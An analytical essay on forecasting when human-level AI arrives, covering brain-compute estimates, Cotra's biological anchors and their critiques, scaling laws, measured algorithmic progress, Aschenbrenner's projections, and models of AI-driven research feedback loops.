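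Moravec argued that slow computers had held back AI software. From 1960 to 1990, he pointed out, AI researchers worked on machines that ran about a million instructions a second, which he estimated was roughly the computing power of an insect. Once they got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. His adviser John McCarthy had thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Later history partly supports Moravec. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, many of the network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. This is good evidence that a shortage of compute can hold AI back, but much weaker evidence that software arrives promptly once the shortage ends.

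### A range instead of a figure

Joseph Carlsmith produced the most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

Carlsmith gave most weight to a count like Bostrom's, but with a much lower firing rate. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, and he judged that this range would plausibly cover learning as well.

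Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, also reworked the retina method. The retina detects edges and movement, but it also does things like anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that give a fuller prediction of its output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP a second, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the brain. He took this as weak evidence that his main range was too low. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 percent.

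An estimate of how much computing power is enough to match the brain may be far above the minimum needed. Carlsmith compared the problem to counting the bricks in the only bridge anyone has seen. The count shows how many bricks suffice for a bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer. The estimate also covers only the computation needed to run a finished mind, and training a model takes far more than running it. One image-recognition network used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

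### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra reworked the argument to focus on training. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, which is close to human-level machine intelligence.

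She began with Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP a second. Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that she raised it to 10^16 after comparing engineered systems with natural ones and concluding that engineers would probably do somewhat worse than evolution.

Cotra then estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. She used six biological anchors, each based on a different assumption about what "training" a brain involves.

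| Anchor | What determines the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | A model with one parameter per byte of the human genome, years per lesson | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
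| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10^37 | 20 or 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The summaries by Epoch AI and Alexander give the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the opposite way round. The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

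The horizon in this table is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement, which is different from METR's time horizon. Feedback is immediate when a model guesses the next word, but might take years when it is learning to run a company. A brain-sized network would have about 10^15 parameters, and Cotra used the scaling laws of the time to estimate that training it would take about 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon. She considered the right horizon the largest uncertainty in her report.

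The lifetime and evolution anchors come from simple multiplication. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP a second for the billion seconds it takes to grow up performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is far higher, partly because human designs usually fall short of nature's, and partly because if 10^24 FLOP were enough, the most expensive systems of 2020 would have been nearly transformative. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by about 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP a second for each animal, about the capacity of a nematode worm, which gives about 10^41 FLOP.

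Three trends then make the required compute affordable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She assumed that the price of compute, about $1 for 10^17 FLOP in 2020, would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

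A simplified calculation combines the trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending. A run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion in 2020. If computing requirements and prices both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls by a factor of 16 to about $600 trillion in 2025, against a budget of $1 billion. Closing that gap takes about 19 doublings. Algorithmic progress contributes 0.4 doublings a year, falling prices 0.4 and rising spending 0.5, so the run becomes affordable around 2040. A requirement 1,000 times larger adds nearly eight years if spending keeps growing at this rate, or about twelve once it has reached its limit.

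Combining all the anchors gave an 8 percent chance of an affordable transformative model by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. In his view, ignorance of any one of these is enough to ruin the forecast. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power but not the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how that knowledge changes the computing power required.

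He also thought the brain was a poor guide to how much computing power a mind needs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on doing an enormous number of slow steps in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little. Alexander illustrated the wider objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that space travel will begin in the year shipbuilders can make a ship as big as the moon.

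Yudkowsky's point about chips suggests that a designed mind could run on less compute than a brain. Carlsmith allowed for that, and the brain can still serve as an upper limit on the compute needed to run one. The objection weakens the training estimates more. Evolution is the only process in Cotra's table that has produced human intelligence from nothing. A child starts with an evolved brain, and nobody had shown that a brain-sized network trained on the estimated number of examples would learn what a person knows. The middle four anchors, which have 75 percent of the weight, are extrapolations from much smaller networks.

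Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded that anyone was unlikely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra had costed, and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. He argued that the anchors were still useful for showing which forecasts would be hard to defend. In his account, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and could afford to repeat the computation of evolution by 2100. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2036, he thought any figure below 10 percent or above 50 percent would be hard to defend.

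This reply is more convincing about late dates than about early ones. If even the most expensive route becomes affordable by some year, a lack of compute is unlikely to delay human-level machine intelligence past that year. But the anchors don't rule out someone finding a cheaper route earlier. Karnofsky therefore had to base his 50 percent ceiling for 2036 on his own judgement about training data and new methods, and many forecasters now give a higher probability.

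Cotra soon moved her own dates earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) she gave a median of about 2040, mainly because she now required only an AI that could automate AI research. Such a system would not need to be able to do every other job, because it would speed up the work of building one that could. She also thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough for such a system.

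One new finding, however, implied a later date. Cotra had assumed that the training data a network needs grows more slowly than its number of parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind found that, for the best use of compute, the two should grow in proportion, so a brain-sized network would need more data than she had assumed. Readers of her update objected that the old training method still worked, so discovering a more efficient one could hardly make human-level machine intelligence harder to reach. The date moves later only if the network has to be brain-sized. A brain is limited to one lifetime of experience, so it may be larger than a network with plentiful data would need to be.

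### What held and what failed

Alexander returned to the report in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. By then, a median in the 2050s looked too late. He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of such models' assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, but her larger error was about algorithms. She assumed they would improve by about 30 percent a year, while the measured figure was about 200 percent.

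Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match an old model had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined problem than on one nobody can yet attempt. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Measured rates vary widely with the task, and progress at the frontier has been faster than that study implied.

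The error looks modest for a single year but becomes large over ten. In a decade, requirements that halve every 2.5 years fall 16-fold, while those that fall threefold each year drop about 59,000-fold. Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending imply that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, and at that rate making up the difference would take another eight years.

Her assumptions implied that effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year when every input was included, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. Correcting the algorithmic figure alone raises her rate to about 8.3-fold, which closes three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The table below starts from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and shows when constant growth at each rate reaches the anchors.

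| Anchor | Median FLOP | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates are too early because they assume that spending keeps growing at these rates, which it cannot do indefinitely. Even so, the faster rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years, more than the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors at either rate. Crox found a similar shift, from 2043 to 2030, by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

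Cotra had published a spreadsheet so that readers could test her assumptions, but it was easy to use it without noticing which one mattered. When Alexander tried it in 2022, he assumed faster algorithmic progress but also lower spending and a slower fall in prices. These changes largely cancelled out, so the median moved only to about 2065. The blogger Nostalgebraist had remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that she had made the model overconfident by entering such inputs as fixed values instead of ranges.

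The anchors are harder to judge, since nobody has yet built a human-level machine. At the corrected rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, so either that figure was too low or measured efficiency gains overstate progress towards human-level ability. Alexander thinks the middle of the range has held up well. He points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He allows that this may have been luck. His critics reply that averaging helps only when each estimate is a reasonable attempt at the answer, and that giving 10 percent of the weight to a sum of computation by nematodes casts doubt on the rest of the method. Readers of Astral Codex Ten also suggested that staff at a large foundation may have felt pressure to reach unsurprising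 dates, though the reader who pressed the point admitted that it was hard to test. Cotra's stated reasons for assuming a slower algorithmic trend are enough to explain the error without such pressure.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late a central date, but it is less clear that his reasoning was right. He expected researchers to find a new approach long before the existing one succeeded. Alexander thinks this has not happened, because developers have mostly kept scaling up the same kind of network and the gains have stayed measurable. His critics point to the extra compute that reasoning models use while they answer. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each took about a hundred times as much as the one before. A large part of GPT-5's improvement therefore came from a source that Cotra's model left out. Defenders of the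 model reply that this source is limited, because users pay for the extra reasoning on every task, and it can soon cost more than hiring a person.

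## The argument from growing compute and better algorithms

Cotra used the brain to estimate how much compute a human-level machine would need. Many forecasters now start from existing models instead. They estimate how much compute and algorithms improved from one generation to the next, and expect another increase of the same size to make models better by a similar amount. They think a model's ability increases with its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

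If they are right, anyone who can forecast the inputs can forecast ability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so outsiders can see much of the compute coming before a company trains a model on it.

### What a scaling law predicts

The argument rests on scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from the 2022 work of Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind:

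L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the extra error caused by the model's limited size and the limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with more compute can increase N, D or both.

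*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) cites experiments that put β at about 0.37. At that value, ten times as much data removes 57 percent of the last term. If the term starts at 1, three successive tenfold increases reduce it to 0.43, 0.18 and then 0.08. Each step takes ten times as much data as the one before and reduces the error by less.

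The scaling law predicts average error over a large body of text, not whether a model can find a bug or prove a theorem. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, illustrates the difference. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5 percent of the problems, and its creators predicted from scaling trends that increasing budgets and model sizes would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. A year later the best score was 50 percent. Minerva, the model that achieved it, answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, a technique the scaling law does not account for.

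### From text to test scores

Later researchers related compute to test scores directly. Ho and colleagues, who combined many benchmarks into one capability scale in 2025, found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, and k is how much capability rises as compute grows. The term b covers everything else, mainly the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimated value of k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, equivalent to about 500 times as much effective compute.

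On any one benchmark, the score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. On the imaginary benchmark used earlier, with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-4 scores 17 percent. Ten times as much effective compute raises the score to 49 percent, a hundred times to 82 percent and a thousand times to 95 percent. The same tenfold increase can therefore add 33 points or 13, depending on where the model starts. This is why models can score poorly on a benchmark for years and then improve quickly while compute grows at a steady rate.

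### Hardware, spending and efficiency

Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. The cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which agrees with the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that, if the same fivefold growth lasts until 2030, the largest training runs will use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

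Genewein and colleagues use lower figures, based on the past decade. They multiply 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. The largest disagreement is over algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Ho's guess also covers better training data and the extra training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model.

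| Yearly growth | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.49 times |
| Spending | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Training compute | about 4 times | 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 10 times (Ho's guess) |
| Effective compute | about 10 times | about 50 times |

Over four years, effective compute grows 10,000-fold on the left-hand figures and about 6 million-fold on the right-hand ones. Most of that difference comes from algorithmic efficiency, the only component that can't be determined from purchase records.

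Spending shows few signs of levelling off. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. However, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than that only by lasting longer or using a larger share of the chips.

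### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and see how much less training compute the later ones needed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU. Ho calculates from such comparisons that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

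With few models to compare, this method can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 244-million-fold in a year. The answer also depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy on an image-recognition test halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent accuracy, near the best then achieved, it halved about every three weeks.

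In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a statistical method instead. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on the same few collections of text, then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more useful at a constant yearly rate. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year, which most writers round to three.

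Ho and colleagues also combined the results of ten versions of their formula and extrapolated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. They cautioned that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later found that much of the efficiency gain appears only in large training runs.

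The higher estimate comes from the 2025 capability scale. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so differences between them reflect compute alone. Across all frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing that by k and taking the exponential gives a yearly efficiency gain of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

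This does not mean that progress doubled between the two studies, because the first measured error on text, while the second measured test scores and included some gains from later stages of training. The second estimate is also very sensitive to k, since better algorithms must explain most of the improvement if compute does little to raise capability. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while the LLaMA 3.1 family gives a twentyfold gain. The full range, from no gain to fiftyfold, easily includes the older estimate.

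#### Selection bias

Companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, which can distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company has ten times as much compute as a rival and its algorithms are twice as efficient. Its model performs as though it had 20 times the rival's compute. An analyst who cannot see the algorithms will attribute the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in compute, and so overestimate the effect of compute. When the best algorithms go to the largest models, the analyst will therefore attribute too much of the improvement over time to growing compute and too little to better algorithms.

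In the opposite case, a company with excellent algorithms may already be ahead with a modest training run and see no need for a larger one. Compute then looks less useful than it is, and algorithmic progress looks faster than it is. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between the quality of the algorithms and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

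Whitfill found some evidence for the second pattern. In the 2024 study's fit, β was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 in experiments that held the algorithms fixed. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so it might be nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole result, the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation. Selection bias is not the only possible cause of the low β, because Ho and colleagues left the constant E out of their preferred formula, which can also make the fitted β smaller. But they reported that including E barely changed the halving time.

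The LLaMA method avoids much of this problem, since models in one family share the same algorithms, but it depends on only twelve models.

#### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from measuring how soon other developers can match a leading model with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the gain in efficiency at 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for the high figure. The commenter argued that their developers had probably used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so the next model to match them was bound to look efficient.

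Catching up can also be easier because a stronger model already exists. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger BERT model's ability and took 3 percent of the compute. Distillation does not help anyone build the first model at a new level of ability, because there is nothing yet to copy. The rate of progress at the frontier is therefore the relevant one for predicting when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, and the lower estimates come closer to measuring it.

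Ho argues that better data, including text written by other models, accounts for most of the measured gains. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. It is hard to believe that differences in design alone could explain such a large gain. If Ho is right, the rate of progress depends on how fast developers can keep improving their data, as well as on new ideas.

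### Aschenbrenner's count

The most widely read version of the argument is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He counted orders of magnitude to argue that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

He calculated that training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that algorithmic efficiency grew by 1 to 2. Over the same period, models went from roughly a preschooler's ability to that of a clever secondary-school pupil. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected compute and algorithms combined to add another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about 5. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year in each would add only 4, so his best guess required companies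 to build the largest computing clusters he considered plausible. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 should take models past the ability of people with doctorates.

He added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". A model may have abilities that it cannot use because it must answer at once, has no tools or cannot retain earlier work. Removing such limits can make it far more useful with little extra training. He thought the greatest opportunity was to let models think for longer. In 2024 they could usefully write a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. He compared millions of tokens to several months of work. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes.

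That suggestion held up well. OpenAI released its first reasoning models a few months later. 80,000 Hours reports that the first, o1, scored 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, about the same as experts, and that its successor, o3, scored higher than the experts. Aschenbrenner had expected models to master the test within a generation or two.

His forecast of compute has also been roughly right. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, between 12 and 60 times as much as GPT-4. He forecast growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which would have given about 15 times as much. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since GPT-4 and continues to, the total increase will reach 4.8 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, close to his best guess.

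The growth has come from different sources than he expected. 80,000 Hours notes that the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has grown more slowly than before. GPT-5 even took less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

The deadline for the main claim is still a year away. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI describes its best internal model as able to do the work of a human intern, which is less than Aschenbrenner forecast. He also expected a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company and take over projects like a new employee. In September 2026, models could finish METR's software tasks with 80 percent reliability only when the tasks took people about three hours or less. If his count of the inputs proves right but no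 such worker appears by the end of 2027, he will have overestimated how much ability a five-order-of-magnitude increase in those inputs would produce.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Reasoning models complicate the idea of effective compute, because the original scaling law covers neither their reinforcement learning nor the extra compute they use for each answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much initial training compute to match o1 on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks. These benchmarks cover subjects with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so the figure would probably be smaller for writing or business strategy.

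In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, frontier models gained about 8 points a year on the capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute and the slope k has not changed, effective compute that grew 12-fold a year before the change must have grown more than 100-fold a year after it. Either efficiency improved abruptly, or reinforcement learning gets more ability out of each unit of compute. In both cases, extending the old growth in inputs would have predicted too little progress. The 80,000 Hours author predicted too little even after reasoning models had arrived. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had nearly mastered it by September 2026.

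Some of this speed was temporary. Reinforcement learning took a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now takes most of it. If its share rises from 1 percent to 50 percent in two years while the whole budget grows fivefold a year, the compute spent on reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, it can grow little faster than the budget. The recent pace can therefore last only if reinforcement learning becomes more efficient or a new source of gains replaces it. 80,000 Hours expects a new source, because one has appeared every year or two so far.

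OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on programming problems rose steadily each time its thinking time was multiplied, up to 100 times the normal amount. Aschenbrenner had estimated the value of thinking time from the board game Hex, in which using 16 times as much compute during play had about the same effect as using 10 times as much in training. The trade-off may be worse for language models. 80,000 Hours suggests that spending 100,000 times as much on an answer might give access to abilities that would otherwise arrive two years later. Effective compute growing 12 times a year would increase only 144 times over those two years.

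Users pay for the extra thinking on every task, but falling prices make this less of an obstacle. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms alone account for about a threefold fall. At that rate, an answer that needs $1,000 of computation now would cost $100 to $200 next year and $10 to $40 the year after. An ability first demonstrated at high cost can therefore become cheap enough for ordinary use within a few years.

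### How much effective compute is human level?

The step from effective compute to human-level ability is the hardest to support. Past ability follows effective compute partly by definition, because researchers measure how much ability has risen, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and call the remainder algorithmic efficiency. This calculation would produce a matching figure for effective compute however ability had changed. The testable claim is that the remainder will keep growing at a predictable rate.

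Even a perfect forecast of effective compute can't date the arrival of human-level AI unless we know how much effective compute it requires. Aschenbrenner based his threshold on a comparison between models and schoolchildren, which he admitted was highly imperfect. A pupil who does well in exams can usually also remember last week's lesson and work on a project for a month. GPT-4 passed the exams but could do neither. Abilities that develop together in people do not develop together in the same way in models, so the next step after a model that matches a secondary-school pupil in exams need not be one that can work as an expert colleague.

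The capability scale replaces the school years with numbers but does not solve the problem. Five orders of magnitude of effective compute add 1.9 units, which would take a model from GPT-4's 1.6 to 3.5. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. 80,000 Hours expects that by around 2028 companies will be able to train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But its article uses revenue and the length of tasks that models can finish to judge whether such a model would be close to human level. Because the threshold comes from measured results, doubts about what those results mean also apply to the forecast.

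One version of the argument does not depend on a threshold. Genewein and colleagues point out that ten years of tenfold annual growth would allow 10 billion copies of an AI for every one that can run today. If the cost of running a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that now takes $1 billion of compute would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. These trends would make today's machine abilities extremely cheap without supplying the ones machines lack, and Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still require people to become the bottleneck.

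Aschenbrenner's best answer to the missing threshold is to spread the probability of reaching human-level machine intelligence over orders of magnitude of effective compute, rather than evenly over the coming decades. Companies are passing through these orders of magnitude quickly now and will slow down once they can no longer multiply their spending, so each year of this decade deserves more probability than a year in the 2040s.

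Suppose the threshold for human-level machine intelligence is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which grows by one order a year through 2030 and by 0.3 a year after that. The chance of reaching the threshold is then about 8 percent in each year through 2030 and 2.5 percent in each later year. The most likely years all fall in this decade, as Aschenbrenner claimed, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is one in three, and the median date is 2037. These results depend on the assumed range, which data on compute cannot settle. If the threshold must lie within the next 6 orders of magnitude, the chance by the end of 2030 rises to two in three and the median moves to the end of 2029.

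## The argument from AI that improves AI

Forecasts based on compute and algorithms usually assume that researchers will keep improving algorithms at about the recent pace. That pace can change if AI systems take over the research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. This process is the main reason people give for expecting machines to pass human level quickly.

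Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used the term "intelligence explosion" for the process in which machines design better machines. Chalmers later relied on the same process. Good's argument started from an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

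The argument gives neither the size of the improvements nor the time they take. If each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half as large as the one before, the improvements never stop, yet their total never exceeds twice the first. Good's argument also starts from a machine well above human level. One machine that does AI research as well as a person adds one researcher to a field that may already have hundreds of thousands. An explosion starting from human level would require a great many such machines, or machines that think much faster than people.

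### Deep causes or past growth

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about what kind of evidence could settle it.

Yudkowsky argued that evolution improved brains, but better brains did not make evolution work any better. People later used their brains to improve tools and knowledge, but they could not redesign the brain itself. An AI that rewrites its own code would improve its ability to make further improvements, so Yudkowsky thought past growth rates were a poor guide to how fast it would advance. He thought a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

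He compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. If the average is only slightly higher, at 1.0006, the process grows without limit.

Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already tested against data. In those data, growth comes from many small innovations that spread between firms, and no single inventor overtakes everyone else. He also thought people had outdone other animals mainly because they could share what they learned. His evidence was the long history of economic growth. He estimated that the forager economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Another speedup of similar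 size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

Hanson's extrapolation therefore predicted rapid change. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the speed of growth than about whether it would occur in one AI project or across the whole economy. Two past transitions are very little data for predicting a third, and they give no particular reason to expect AI to cause it. Yudkowsky had identified a cause but had no measurement of its strength.

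He tried to supply one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which is about how much thinking ability a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, report that he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and predicted an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. One of his arguments was that the human brain evolved from an ape's in a few million years, with no sign that each further improvement took evolution much longer than the last. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns near human level, but much of what people can do comes from accumulated culture, as Hanson had argued.

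### A model of the feedback loop

More recent work combines the two approaches by using the record of past research to estimate the strength of the feedback loop in the causal argument.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the idea with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months.

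The general version comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it in essentially this form:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as algorithms get better.

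Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so L doubles too. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1.

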